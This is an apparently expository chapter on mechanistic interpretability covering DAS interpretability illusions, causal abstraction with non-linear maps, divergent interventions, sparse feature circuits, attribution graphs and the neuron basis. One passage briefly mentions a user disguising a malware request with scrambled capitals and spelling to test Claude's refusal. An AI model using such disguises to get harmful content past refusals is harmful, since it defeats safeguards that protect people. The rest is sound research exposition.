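Makelov and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which write the position of the repeated name, and the name movers, which use it. The original circuit study found no significant role for this MLP. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the position among this MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both directions on new names, objects and places, and on a sentence template that was not in the DAS training data.

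The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the neuron space have no effect on its output. These dimensions make up the matrix's null space. To check for an illusion, the researchers removed the part of the direction that lies in the null space and swapped activations along what remained. If the network uses the direction, the swap should still work. Every dimension of the residual stream can affect some later component, so there they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the three name movers' queries.

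Every swap reversed the position, so a successful swap makes the model give the repeated name a higher logit than the other name. A 100% drop in the logit difference means the two names have equal logits on average.

| What they swapped | Drop in logit difference | Model outputs the repeated name |
|---|---|---|
| Entire MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
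| Entire residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The residual-stream direction passes the check. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention between the two names; for random directions, the similarity is about 0.03. The S-inhibition heads write to it, as the known circuit would predict. DAS can therefore find a variable that the network uses. The MLP direction, however, behaves like v in the small network, since it loses most of its effect without the ignored part and the entire MLP has almost no effect.

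The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues gave the MLP random weights of a similar scale and trained DAS on the resulting activations. They kept the real MLP's output and added only the change that a swap produced in the random MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect than the one it had found in the real MLP. The random MLP receives the position from the residual stream, and its output can reach the direction that the name movers use, so the layer's location is enough to create such a direction. Makelov and colleagues expect to find one in most MLPs that lie between a component that writes a variable and a component that uses it.

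### Editing a fact without finding it

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in factual recall. They trained DAS on MLP activations in GPT-2 XL, using pairs of prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Swapping one direction often made the model give the other landmark's city. This effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction in the null space, and swapping the entire MLP activation had almost no effect.

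This helps explain a puzzle about ROME, a method that changes a fact by editing one MLP's output matrix. Earlier work by Hase and colleagues had found that such edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. ROME changes the matrix W to W + abᵀ, so on activation x the layer's output gains

(b · x) a.

A swap along a direction v makes a similar change by adding (the change along v) × Wv. Both changes depend on one direction of the neuron space and add a vector in one direction of the output. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits with interventions on a single direction, and the two were very similar in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the direction's null-space part, the share of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that remained was always less than 0.1%.

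An edit that works through a dormant route is fine for someone who only wants to change the model's answer, but its success doesn't show that the edited layer had stored the fact.

### Whether to call it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They think these directions reflect real facts about distributed representations. They also argue that the null-space check rejects directions that everyone accepts. For example, the first unit in the small network clearly carries the input. But the output depends on the hidden units only through the direction (1, 0, 2), and the part of (1, 0, 0) along that direction is (0.2, 0, 0.4). When Wu and colleagues swap along this vector, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

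That result depends on using a vector shorter than 1. A swap along a one-dimensional subspace uses a vector of length 1, and rescaling (0.2, 0, 0.4) to that length brings the output to exactly 5. Rescaling therefore removes the loss completely in this network, although according to a footnote in the reply it would make the loss larger. The rescaled check doesn't expose v either, because v's remaining part also points along (1, 0, 2) and so gives 5 too.

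The check does expose v if the first unit counts as a separate component, like the residual stream running past an MLP. The null space of the other two units is then the second unit's axis. Removing that axis from v leaves only the part along the third unit, and swapping that part has no effect. Whether v is an illusion therefore depends on how the network is divided into components. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the axes can be rotated so that v carries the input, another axis is disconnected and the last is dormant. They reply that in GPT-2 a similar rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream, and that different kinds of component seem to have different functions. Their case against the latent variable relies on the architecture's own components being meaningful units.

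Wu and colleagues also object to the measurements. They regard an IIA of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, given that the model gets 91.6% of the prompts right. They also warn that the logit difference can drop by a large percentage when the output probabilities barely change. For example, if the right name's probability falls from 50.5% to 50.25% and the other name has the rest, the logit difference has halved. The warning is fair, but the average logit difference on the IOI prompts starts at about 3.3, so a drop of 46.7% is roughly 1.5 logits, which cuts the odds in favour of the right name by a factor of nearly five.

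A low IIA is weak evidence that a component carries no information about a variable, as Wu and colleagues' experiments show. They repeated the search for the position and found an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. The attention output in layer 8 reached 48%, but each head scored 0% alone, including the S-inhibition head L8H6. Wu and colleagues conclude that the heads carry the position jointly. The MLP's 4% could similarly reflect a real but partial effect.

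Their objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Any network that gives answers fits the trivial algorithm "return the source's answer", and a direction fitted to one pair may not work for any other. The objection doesn't affect the IOI result, which held on new prompts.

Both sides agree that the residual stream is the better place to find the position, but they disagree about what the MLP direction means. Wu and colleagues say that a well-supported case of this kind would be interesting evidence of latent causal structure. Makelov and colleagues concede that the MLP might contain two meaningful subspaces whose effects cancel, but think it unlikely that every MLP between two communicating components would contain such a pair. The random-weight experiment supports Makelov and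 colleagues on how to explain ordinary behaviour, because it shows that intervening on the direction has an effect whether or not training gave the layer any role in the task.

### A map that can fit any algorithm

DAS considers only rotations and reflections of the activation space. The definition of causal abstraction also permits non-linear alignment maps, as long as they are invertible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this freedom makes the definition almost empty. If a network and an algorithm both solve a task, some alignment map gives a perfect match between them under four further conditions:

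- The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer (input-injectivity).
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation vector that produces it (output-surjectivity).
- The network is large enough to give each variable its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.

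These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers with random initial weights satisfy the second one with probability 1.

The adding network from the previous section, with its variable S1 for the sum of the first two numbers, shows how the proof works. The network's activations on [4, 5, 6] differ from those on every other input, so a complicated enough map can pick out this input and set the coordinate for S1 to a value that stands for 9, even if the network never computes 9.

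When we copy that coordinate into the run on [1, 3, 5], the other coordinates still identify the base input, whose third number is 5, so the algorithm predicts 14. To continue the run, the map has to turn the new coordinates back into activations. Any activation vector from which the network outputs 14 will work. Output-surjectivity guarantees that there is one, and small changes to it leave the output the same, so there are infinitely many. Doing this for every possible combination gives an IIA of 100%, with the map performing all the addition.

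Once DAS has fixed the rotation and the coordinates to swap, a single formula determines the result of every swap, so the results can't be set individually.

The proof also depends on activations that the network never produces on ordinary inputs. The map must be invertible, and the natural activations already correspond to unswapped coordinates, so it sends new combinations of coordinates to unused vectors. The swap along v is a small example, since it produced the unused vector (1, 3, 2).

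### Perfect scores on random networks

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent could find one. They built non-linear maps from a reversible neural network, which can be run backwards exactly, and applied them to Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was IOI, and the algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the subject of the second clause was the first or the second name. With a complex enough map, the IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. These models couldn't do the task, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves it.

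They also repeated the hierarchical-equality experiment. With linear maps, the scores for the two algorithms with equality variables fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original study. With non-linear maps, they were nearly perfect in all three layers, so the scores no longer indicated where the network represented the equalities. A randomly initialised network reached over 80%.

The third algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, stayed at about 50% even with the non-linear map. Further experiments suggested that the activations contained this information but the map was too small to use it.

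As the network learns, simpler maps can reach a high IIA. The 410-million-parameter model began to do IOI at around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers gave a nearly perfect IIA throughout training, including before the first step. A four-layer map did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only later in training. The linear map came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

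### Restricting the search

Researchers usually require the map to be linear, and the theorem does not apply under that restriction. Sutter and colleagues find it intuitive that the linear map tracks the real representation, since its score rises with the model's ability, but they say they cannot justify this formally. They also cite evidence that some representations are curved, with days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix. A circle fits inside a two-dimensional subspace, so DAS could still swap the whole day-of-the-week variable, but its rotation may not separate variables that the network combines in a curved form.

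A linear search can still give misleading results. The MLP direction in GPT-2 was linear, and so were the alignments that DAS found in the random-weight version of Alpaca.

Testing on new inputs can expose a map that has memorised its training examples. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing on IOI, the non-linear map's IIA on the new names was low. This result is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't say whether anyone can learn the map from limited data or whether the map would work on other inputs. The alignments in Alpaca are more credible because they transferred to different price ranges and wording. But testing on new inputs would not have exposed the problem with the MLP direction, which kept its effect on new names and a new template.

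Researchers who limit the map's complexity must choose how much to allow, a problem already familiar from work on probes. A powerful probe can learn to compute a property for itself, so its success may be weak evidence about the network. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers proposed several ways to balance a probe's complexity against its accuracy but never agreed on one.

Running the same search on a randomly initialised network at least provides a baseline. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the eight-layer map scores nearly 100% both before and after training, so its high score is no evidence that the model learned the algorithm. The linear map's score rises a great deal with training, which is some evidence that the model did. This comparison is particularly important for the non-linear methods that improved on DAS in the 2025 shared task.

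Even a large gap between trained and random networks doesn't show that the trained network normally uses the variable. To find out whether it does, Makelov and colleagues recommend searching at bottlenecks such as the residual stream and then testing the variable's role in more detail. Their residual-stream direction was convincing because it was connected to the components known to write and use the position. Researchers can do this kind of check only when they already know something about the circuit, so it is less available for behaviours they understand poorly.

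### Activations that natural inputs don't produce

The swap along v and the map in the theorem both put the network into states that it doesn't reach by itself. Grant and colleagues, in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that ordinary interventions do this too. Suppose a network's natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), which are both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that swapping coordinates will eventually leave the natural region for almost any shape. The exception is a box with sides parallel to the axes, because every combination of allowed values is itself allowed.

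They then measured this divergence for three common methods: shifting activations along the average difference between two groups, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapping with Boundless DAS. One measure was the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. For all three methods, the changed activations were further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other.

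Divergence is sometimes harmless. If a change lies in the null space of the next matrix, the matrix's output stays the same. More generally, the change δ is harmless to a later computation f if

f(h + δ) = f(h)

for every activation h of interest. Some large changes also do no damage. If later layers depend only on whether a value is positive or negative, raising it from 2 to 20 has no effect on them, even if natural values never exceed 3.

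Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. A change that alters what happens in an intermediate layer but leaves the final output the same is harmless if the claim is only about the output, but not if it is about that layer.

Grant and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. The first is an intervention that activates a hidden pathway and so produces the behaviour that the hypothesis predicts, as the swap along v does. The second is a change in behaviour that the test doesn't reveal. Suppose the small network also added max(0, h₃ − 5) to its output, a term that is always zero on natural inputs. A swap from 5 into 1 sets h₃ to 2 and gives the expected output of 5. A swap from 13 into 1 sets h₃ to 6 and gives 14 instead of 13, an error that a researcher who tested only small numbers would miss.

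To address this, they add a penalty to the DAS training objective that keeps the activations after a swap closer to natural ones. When they tried it with Boundless DAS in the 7-billion-parameter setting of the Alpaca study, it reduced the divergence without changing the accuracy of the interventions. This is mildly reassuring about the Alpaca result, because the swaps still worked without the part of the divergence that the penalty removed.

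Penalising all divergence can favour the wrong direction, as the small network shows. Its natural activations lie on the line (t, t, 0). Swapping the first unit, which really carries the input, gives (5, 1, 0), at a distance of 2.83 from the line. The swap along v gives (1, 3, 2), which is closer, at 2.45. If the distance leaves out the second unit, which has no effect on the output, the correct swap has a distance of 0 and the misleading one a distance of 2. Grant and colleagues developed a second penalty that similarly counts only divergence along the causal dimensions. In synthetic tasks, it made interventions work better on inputs outside the training distribution. They present both penalties as a first step. To apply the second, a researcher still has to identify the causal dimensions, which the search was meant to find.

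### Whole components

Replacing a component's entire output avoids some of these problems. It doesn't use a learned alignment map that could itself compute the algorithm. If the new output comes from another input, it is also a value the component actually produces, so the swap can't combine a disconnected direction with a dormant one inside the component. This is why swapping GPT-2's entire MLP activation didn't reproduce the effect of the DAS direction. However, such a swap would also miss two meaningful subspaces that cancelled each other out.

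Divergence remains a problem, because outputs that each occur naturally may never occur together. The argument about the disc also applies when the two coordinates are the outputs of two attention heads. For example, the heads outside the IOI circuit acted differently once the circuit had changed. Replacing a component's output with zero can even give it a value that it never naturally has.

Lin and Liu (2026) therefore list, among the assumptions behind activation patching, that the patch doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits.

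*Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* examined ten prominent papers and found that none had a section setting out its identification assumptions.

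## Circuits built from learned features

In the Alpaca study, the researchers had to name a variable before they could search for it. Researchers can instead learn many features from the activations without naming them, then trace how those features affect one another and the output, as Wang and colleagues traced the effects of attention heads. The nodes of the resulting graph come from a second model trained on the activations, and the connections between them run through the original network's known weights.

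### The objective of a sparse autoencoder

The second model is often a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It converts an activation vector x into a list of feature activations, f₁, f₂ and so on, most of which are zero. It then rebuilds x as a sum of learned vectors:

x̂ = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b.

Each vᵢ is a vector of length 1 that belongs to one feature, and b is a constant vector. In its usual form, training minimises

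loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …),

averaged over many activations. The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. On its own it would settle very little, because the SAE has far more features than x has entries, and so has countless ways of rebuilding each activation. The second term, called an L1 penalty, charges λ for each unit of feature activation, which favours reconstructions from a few features.

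The penalty also guarantees some error. Suppose x lies 3 units along v₁ and no other feature points that way. The loss is then (3 − f₁)² + λf₁, which is smallest at f₁ = 3 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the best activation is 2.9 instead of 3, and a contribution weaker than 0.1 gets no activation, so all of it ends up in the error.

### Subject-verb agreement in Pythia

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream in every layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation vector has entries. The reconstructions missed 1% to 15% of the variance, and the researchers kept the missing part, ε = x − x̂, as a node of its own:

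x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

This equation is exact, so the features and the error can replace x in the computation graph without changing the model's output. A researcher can then patch a single feature as she would a head. For example, she can run the model on "The teacher", set the feature to the value it takes on "The teachers", and measure the change in log P(are) − log P(is). Because there are so many features, Marks and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients instead of patching each one. They averaged the gradients over ten points because the simplest estimate was too low in the earliest layers. They kept the features with large effects and scored the connections between them in a similar way.

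The resulting circuits were tested on four kinds of sentence by replacing the activation of every node outside the circuit with its average. Fewer than 100 nodes preserved most of the model's performance, whereas circuits built from neurons needed about 1,500 to preserve half. The scores cover only layer 2 onward, because nodes in the earliest layers respond to particular words, and the test sentences used different words from the sentences used to find the circuits.

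The comparison understates how small neuron circuits can be, because Marks and colleagues counted the entries of an MLP's output as neurons. Arora and colleagues found that the gap in circuit size largely disappears when the circuits use the MLP's actual neurons.

The feature circuits' success depends partly on the error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Removing the errors in the residual stream severely damaged performance, but removing those in the attention and MLP outputs did less harm.

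The researchers raised the threshold for keeping a node to get a circuit small enough to label by hand. This left 86 nodes for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to agree with "athlete". The circuit makes sense as an algorithm in which some features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs, while others detect the end of the relative clause and carry the subject's number there. But its faithfulness is only 0.21, meaning that it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

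### Removing a gender shortcut

Marks and colleagues also put features to practical use. They trained a classifier on Pythia's activations to tell professors from nurses in short biographies, but every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman. The classifier could therefore score perfectly in training by detecting gender. Testing it on a set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession showed that it relied largely on gender.

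To repair the classifier, the researchers computed a circuit of 67 features for its answers. They looked at the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, and judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, such as ones that promote words associated with women. They set those 55 to zero. This method, called SHIFT, needs no biographies of female professors or male nurses. The table gives accuracy in percent on the balanced test set. The second column shows the percentage of answers that match the person's gender, so 50 is ideal.

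| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Correct profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| 55 features removed by human judgement | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| The same, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features removed using balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons removed using balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
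| Trained on balanced labels from the start | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The repaired classifier is almost as good as one that never had the shortcut. For the worst group, selecting features by human judgement even worked better than selecting them using labels, perhaps because a person can recognise a gender feature even when its average effect is small. The researchers could not run SHIFT with neurons because they found almost none of them interpretable. The experiment covers one shortcut in a very small model, but the test is demanding because it scores the edited classifier on people unlike any in its training data.

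### From a prompt to an attribution graph

An SAE describes the activations before and after an MLP but not the computation in between. To learn how one feature affects another through an MLP, a researcher still has to trace the effect through the MLP's neurons. A transcoder avoids this by learning to predict the MLP's output from its input using sparse features, so it can replace the MLP.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x(*l*) is the stream at layer *l* and a(*l*) the list of feature activations there, then

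a(*l*) = JumpReLU(W(*l*) x(*l*)),

ŷ(*l*) = D(1→*l*) a(1) + … + D(*l*→*l*) a(*l*),

where JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero, W and D are learned matrices, and ŷ(*l*) is the predicted MLP output. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ(*l*) − y(*l*)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c ‖dᵢ‖ aᵢ).

The first sum is over the layers, where y(*l*) is the true MLP output. The second is over the features, where dᵢ contains all the output weights of feature *i*. Because tanh levels off at 1, a very active feature adds hardly more to the penalty than a moderately active one, which brings the penalty closer to a count of active features.

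Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP with the transcoder and call the result the replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, their largest version had 10 million features and chose the same next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts, which excluded the easiest ones, where the original was more than 80% confident. A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining any single answer, so they build a corrected version for each prompt they study. This version adds the transcoder's errors on that prompt back in as error nodes. It also freezes the attention patterns (how much weight each head gives to each position) and the layer normalisation divisors at their values from the original run.

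The corrected model's output on that prompt matches the original exactly, though only because the correction forces it to. The real gain is that every connection between features is now linear. The contribution of a source feature to a target is

contribution = (source's activation) × (weight between them),

and the target's input is the sum of its contributions. If two features with activations 2 and 1 feed a third through weights of 0.5 and −0.3, they contribute 1.0 and −0.3, and the third receives 0.7. An attribution graph shows these contributions from the prompt's tokens through the features to the output. Error nodes have outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so a trace that reaches one stops there.

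Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections between nodes. Pruning keeps the nodes and connections that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. It typically removes 90% of the nodes while losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes, while preserving more of the explanation required 236.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

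*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work out the state first, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

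The researchers labelled the features in the graph by the texts that activate them and grouped features with related meanings by hand. In the resulting diagram, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, and "capital" features promote a group that makes the model name a capital. Both routes lead to features that promote the word "Austin". The diagram also has a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both the two-step method and a shortcut.

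The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by suppressing groups of features in Claude itself, one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capital of another state. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it continue with something other than a capital. When they suppressed "Texas" in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

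The swap is an interchange intervention, with the Dallas prompt as the base and the Oakland prompt as the source. The source is poorly chosen by the standard of the Alpaca study, because the answer to the Oakland prompt is also "Sacramento". The output would therefore be the same whether the inserted features carried the state or the finished answer. A source prompt that mentioned California without asking for a capital would distinguish these possibilities. The activity of the "California" features on text about California in general favours the two-step reading, as do the suppression tests, which affected the state and the request for a capital separately.

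Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic, because the interventions hold MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects on features before that layer match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's output. They also fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust either to fit the results. But they suppressed features by setting them to negative values, which JumpReLU never produces, so the tests may have put the model into states it doesn't reach on ordinary text.

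### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues measure coverage within a graph in two ways. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence on the output that a researcher can trace back to the prompt's tokens. On a representative prompt in the 18-layer model, completeness was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61 before pruning. Coverage is much lower for unusual text. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes,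 and the graph could not show why Claude refused.

Freezing attention also leaves out why a head attends to a particular token. If a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that a head attends there because the word before it was "Aunt". Freezing attention would hide much of the IOI circuit for the same reason, since the S-inhibition heads work by changing which name the name movers attend to. Older methods based on whole heads explain these behaviours better.

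Where the graphs apply, they predict the effects of interventions moderately well. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature in the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same small changes in the original and the corrected model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences built up over many layers.

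### Whether the features are the network's own variables

A graph can correctly predict the effects of interventions and still use the wrong variables, partly because the dictionary's training objective can favour them. Suppose a network adds a vector u to the residual stream on every city name, and also adds a perpendicular vector v when the city is Paris, both of length 1. The activation for "Paris" is then u + v. A dictionary with features along u and v reconstructs it with two activations of 1, at a penalty of 2λ. A second dictionary, with features along u and u + v, reconstructs it with a single activation of √2, at a penalty of about 1.41λ. The second dictionary therefore has the lower loss, even though its "city" feature is off when the city is Paris.

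Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this problem, known as feature absorption, with a feature for US cities other than New York and Los Angeles. They also found a related problem, feature splitting. They wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but no feature was active on all of them, and the features became more specific as the transcoder grew.

The features an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary. Lin and Liu describe experiments in which Leask and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of different sizes on the same model and inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. About a third of the larger SAE's features had no counterpart in the smaller, which could simply mean that the smaller list is incomplete. A more serious problem is that other features of the larger SAE were combinations of the smaller one's, so neither list contains the basic units.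 Lin and Liu infer that, without a privileged set of features, the decomposition is arbitrary up to rotation. This goes too far, because sparsity rules out most rotations, though it still allows more than one decomposition.

Two SAEs of the same size can also learn different features if training starts from different random weights, or seeds. If activations are spread evenly around a circle, for example, rotating the whole dictionary by any angle leaves the average error and the average penalty unchanged, so the seed determines which rotation training arrives at. Song therefore recommends checking features against a second training run. But agreement between seeds shows only that the objective favours the same features each time. In the Paris example, every run could learn the same "city" feature with a hole in it, although the network uses u for all cities.

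Features also may not reflect what the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites Heap and colleagues (2025) as part of the evidence that interpretability methods, including SAEs, can produce plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using the standard analysis of the time, found regions that seemed to respond to human emotions.

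A random network could yield readable features whose structure comes from the text. If the network turns each word into its own random vector, an SAE can learn one feature for "dog" and another for "Paris", and people will find both easy to interpret. High interpretability ratings are therefore weak evidence about a trained network unless the same procedure does clearly worse on a random one. Méloux and colleagues similarly want researchers to test an explanation against explicit alternatives. The gender experiment provides stronger evidence because it scored the features by how well the edited classifier worked.

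### Useful without being unique

The usual defence of learned features is that they can be useful without being the only correct ones. Ameisen and colleagues similarly say that other units, even MLP neurons, can take the place of their transcoder features and still produce useful insights. They expect better methods to replace their own.

The Paris example shows why this can work. Removing both features from the activation for "Paris" subtracts u + v with either dictionary. Removing only the "city" feature subtracts u with the first dictionary and nothing with the second. So a claim about a group of features can stay true under a change of dictionary that would make a claim about one feature false. SHIFT removed 55 features together, and the Dallas experiments also intervened on groups.

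The defence works only if the groups have boundaries in the right places. If an SAE learned one feature for "female nurse", just as it merges "city" and "Paris", nobody could remove the gender part and keep the profession part. Researchers also form the groups by hand, which makes it harder to say what another team would have found.

### The return to neurons

In autumn 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire proposed, as a working hypothesis, that researchers had misread the classic evidence for superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can understand most neurons in modern models directly, without training a second model to untangle them.

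In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts language model. Each of its layers has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. The researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the selected experts' neuron activations to zero on every token. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into distinct functions. Most neurons had a single function, or one that mattered far more than the rest.

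AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron by running experiments on it. Given the description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom mentions what a neuron responds to. In a harder test, the neuron was removed and its strong activations were replaced with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

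How sparse the neurons are depends on how they are counted. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) pointed out that Goodfire had left one expert, which is active on every token, out of the ablation. Including it raises the share of neurons kept from about 8% to about 18%, or to 12% with a more efficient way of choosing them. The reply also measured 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, so a full account of any one prediction involves more neurons in the larger model.

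In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), of Anthropic's fellows programme, took a different approach. They considered what a neuron contributes as well as what activates it, which is possible because a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" on two very different prompts, one about who wrote a Gospel and the other about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The neuron's output shows that it does the same job on both prompts, even though its inputs seem unrelated and an automatic description of them doesn't mention "John".

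In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron could contribute different things on different occasions. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

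The companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), compared neurons, which needed no extra training, with trained tools. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search. They steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods.

Neurons have a clear advantage over learned features in identifiability, because they don't depend on a separate training run that might find different ones the next time, and two researchers who record a neuron on the same prompt get the same number. Researchers still have to choose how to describe a neuron. "Promotes John" and "responds to passwords and scripture" could both be accurate for the same neuron on the same data, and the researcher has to choose the description that explains what the network does with it. Choosing a circuit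 also remains difficult, since different subsets of neurons may reproduce the same behaviour.

### Large connections that do nothing

Given good features or readable neurons, one might try to work out the network's algorithm from the connections between them. If one unit adds the vector d to the residual stream and another computes its input by taking the dot product of the stream with the vector e, the direct weight between them is d · e. Researchers call this a virtual weight, and it is the same on every prompt.

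Many virtual weights exist only because the stream is too small to give every unit its own perpendicular direction. For example, three vectors of length 1 in a plane can't all be perpendicular to each other. If they are spread evenly, 120 degrees apart, every pair has a dot product of −0.5, so each unit affects the other two even if none of those effects is useful. Interference weights are connections that are useless or harmful for this reason. Attribution graphs largely avoid them by including only features that are active on a single prompt, but they give little information about other prompts.

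In the Anthropic study *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found such weights in a trained one-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. On the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model correctly predicts "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" to any output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Both ends of this connection are ordinary tokens, so an SAE's mistakes can't be the cause and better features would not remove it.

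To sort the connections, the researchers gave each one two scores. Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove the connection, so a harmful one scores below zero. Effectiveness estimates how much the connection changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse. If a connection adds s to the logit of a token that has probability p, its effectiveness on that input is about

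½ s² p(1 − p).

A connection that adds 2 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of 0.0002, while one that adds 1 to a token with a probability of 0.5 has an effectiveness of 0.125. The second connection is half as large but about 600 times as effective. The weight from "IN" to "utions" resembles the first case, because "utions" is never a plausible continuation there. When Turner and colleagues ranked the connections from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped far down the list and "E" rose to second place.

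The largest weights were helpful for some features, such as one active on Chinese text, where they promoted pieces of Chinese characters. For another feature, active on the endings of French words, the largest weights led to Arabic script and were useless or harmful. Researchers reading the raw weights can't tell these cases apart without going back to the data.

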